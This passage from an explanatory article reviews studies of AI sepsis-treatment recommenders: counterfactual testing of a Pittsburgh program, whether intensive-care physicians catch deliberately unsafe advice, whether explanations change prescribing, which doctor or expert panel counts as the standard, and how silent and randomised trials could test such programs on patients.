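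To pass this test, a program has to respond in a sensible direction but need not choose the doctor's dose. A program that improves on current practice can therefore pass, but so can one that responds far too weakly or too strongly. A sound program can also fail, because lactate can rise for reasons other than poor circulation, such as liver failure, and changing it alone may create a combination of readings that no real patient would have.

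To test the Pittsburgh program this way, a researcher would have to change the original pressure readings and let the circulation network recalculate the values it infers from them. If the researcher lowered only the MAP in the program's 41-number state, the inferred resistance and stroke volume would still be based on the old blood pressure.

### Do doctors notice dangerous advice?

Once a program is in use, the doctor who reads its recommendation is the last check. In the 2025 study, Festor and colleagues tested this check with 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Four of the six were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

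The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure rises to 92% when it includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse followed a script to try to change the physician's mind, and persuaded two junior doctors to accept the recommendation.

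How well this would protect patients depends on how often a program's recommendations are unsafe. If one in ten were unsafe, physicians with these rates would stop about 34 of every 100 recommendations, including 26 safe ones. About two unsafe ones would get through. If some of the 26 were improvements on current practice, patients would lose the benefit.

The test was also fairly easy. An independent panel had confirmed that most clinicians would consider the unsafe doses inappropriate, and a program's mistakes may be much harder to recognise than such extreme doses. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which may have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be on a ward.

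### Do explanations help?

The simulated program also displayed four kinds of explanation, including the most important measurements and the predicted change in mortality. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the same team analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. Their eyes rested on the program's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations alone, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference the study was too small to confirm. The physicians do not seem to have relied on the explanations to work out what was wrong with the unsafe advice.

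Explanations also made little difference in a larger experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. On a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation showing the measurements most important to it. Compared with no advice, the recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted it by 85 mL an hour. Both shifted the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

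Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. Several doctors commented that the measurements listed in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. The program may have found a pattern doctors don't know about, or it may have been using irrelevant information, and doctors cannot tell which from a list of measurements.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. The researchers used a rebuilt AI Clinician and chose moments when its recommendation differed from doctors' most common choice. Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with an explanation of the patient's state, but explanations did not appear to make them agree with it more often. Because everyone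 saw the versions in the same order, growing familiarity may explain part of the higher rating.

Some clinicians ignored the program throughout, and some accepted at least part of its advice every time. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group negotiated, for example by following the advice on fluid but delaying the vasopressor. A trial that recorded only whether clinicians followed the advice would miss this negotiation.

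### When the advice is plausible but poor

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. The program finds the 100 most similar recorded cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them, without using reinforcement learning. The team evaluated it on past records using the Pittsburgh reward. They print the SOFA term as a multiple of the change in score, which supports the view that the version in the Pittsburgh paper is a misprint. They excluded data from patients with comfort-care orders.

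Across 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the program's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the doctors'. In patients with abnormal results in at least five organ systems or groups of tests, it was 2.98 points lower. That second difference could be due to chance, but the drop compared with simpler cases was statistically significant, so the advice seemed to be worst for the complex patients a doctor might most want help with.

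The team then chose six difficult cases and gave 228 American critical-care physicians four to six of them each. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the program's advice. Each physician received one of three kinds of advice, and made one decision with no advice at all:

| Advice | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
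|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, although a single recommendation worked significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself (second row).

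Seeing a treatment recommended raised the share of physicians who chose it from 8% to 27%, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But many physicians chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, for example by accepting the fluid plan and changing the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, these alternatives were often the top-rated treatments. A few physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

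Evaluating the program alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about these cases, because physicians who used its poor advice did at least about as well as physicians without it. Conversely, a program with excellent advice might achieve little if physicians changed its best recommendations back towards their usual practice.

### Which doctor is the standard?

These experiments also show how much doctors differ when they have the same information. In the 2026 study, physicians without advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 options. The experts' scores differed by more than three points on a seven-point scale for 28 of the 88 treatments they rated, and they had to settle those ratings by discussion. In the simulated ward, Nagendran and colleagues found that a physician's first fluid dose was on average 217 mL an hour away from the group's mean, more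 than twice the shift that AI advice caused in the study of 86 doctors.

One patient in the 2023 think-aloud study was a 63-year-old woman whose blood pressure was low despite fluids and a vasopressor. The program recommended more fluid and no change in the vasopressor. Her own doctor had raised the vasopressor and left the fluid unchanged, but most of the senior physicians who saw her case without AI advice chose what the program recommended. Whether the recommendation counts as correct therefore depends on whether it is compared with her recorded treatment or with the senior physicians' choices.

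A panel of experts is a better standard than one doctor's recorded choice, because it averages out individual habits and can consider the case without time pressure. But the panel can only judge treatments by what experts currently understand. If a program recommended a treatment that saves more lives but that the panel rated poorly, the recommendation would be scored as bad advice in the 2026 experiment.

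### From test cases to patients

Nanayakkara and colleagues do not claim that their program would achieve better outcomes than clinicians, and they left open whether its recommendations make clinical sense. The checks described above could partly answer that question without involving patients. For example, doctors could read a random sample of the recommendations, including cases where the program's copies disagree, alongside the inferred resistance and stroke volume.

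In 2019, the AI Clinician's developers wrote that it was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device and would first need prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients as they are treated. By 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* referred to an ongoing prospective evaluation. In 2026, the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still described most of the evidence on AI for sepsis care as retrospective. The randomised vasopressin trial discussed earlier did not test a learned program.

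A natural first step with new patients is a silent test, in which the program runs on live hospital data but nobody treating the patients sees its advice. This can reveal practical problems that don't appear in tidy research data, such as laboratory results that arrive too late or infusion rates that nurses enter afterwards. When a doctor's choice differs from the program's advice, researchers can ask why while the doctor still remembers the patient, and may learn of family decisions or examination findings missing from the records. A silent test cannot show whether the advice would have helped, because patients receive the treatment their doctors chose.

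Only a trial in which some doctors receive the advice and others do not can show whether giving doctors the advice lowers mortality, and it may need to be very large. Suppose that always following a policy would lower mortality from 30% to 25%. A trial with about 2,500 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. If doctors follow the advice in only one in five of the decisions where it matters, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, mortality would fall only to 29%. The trial would then need about 65,000 patients for the same chance of detecting the drop.

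A trial that found no benefit would also be hard to interpret, since the advice might be poor or doctors might have ignored it. To help separate these explanations, researchers could record what each doctor intended to do before seeing the recommendation, as the researchers did in the simulated ward. They could also identify patients whose treatment changed because of a disagreement and compare them with similar patients whose doctors never saw the advice.
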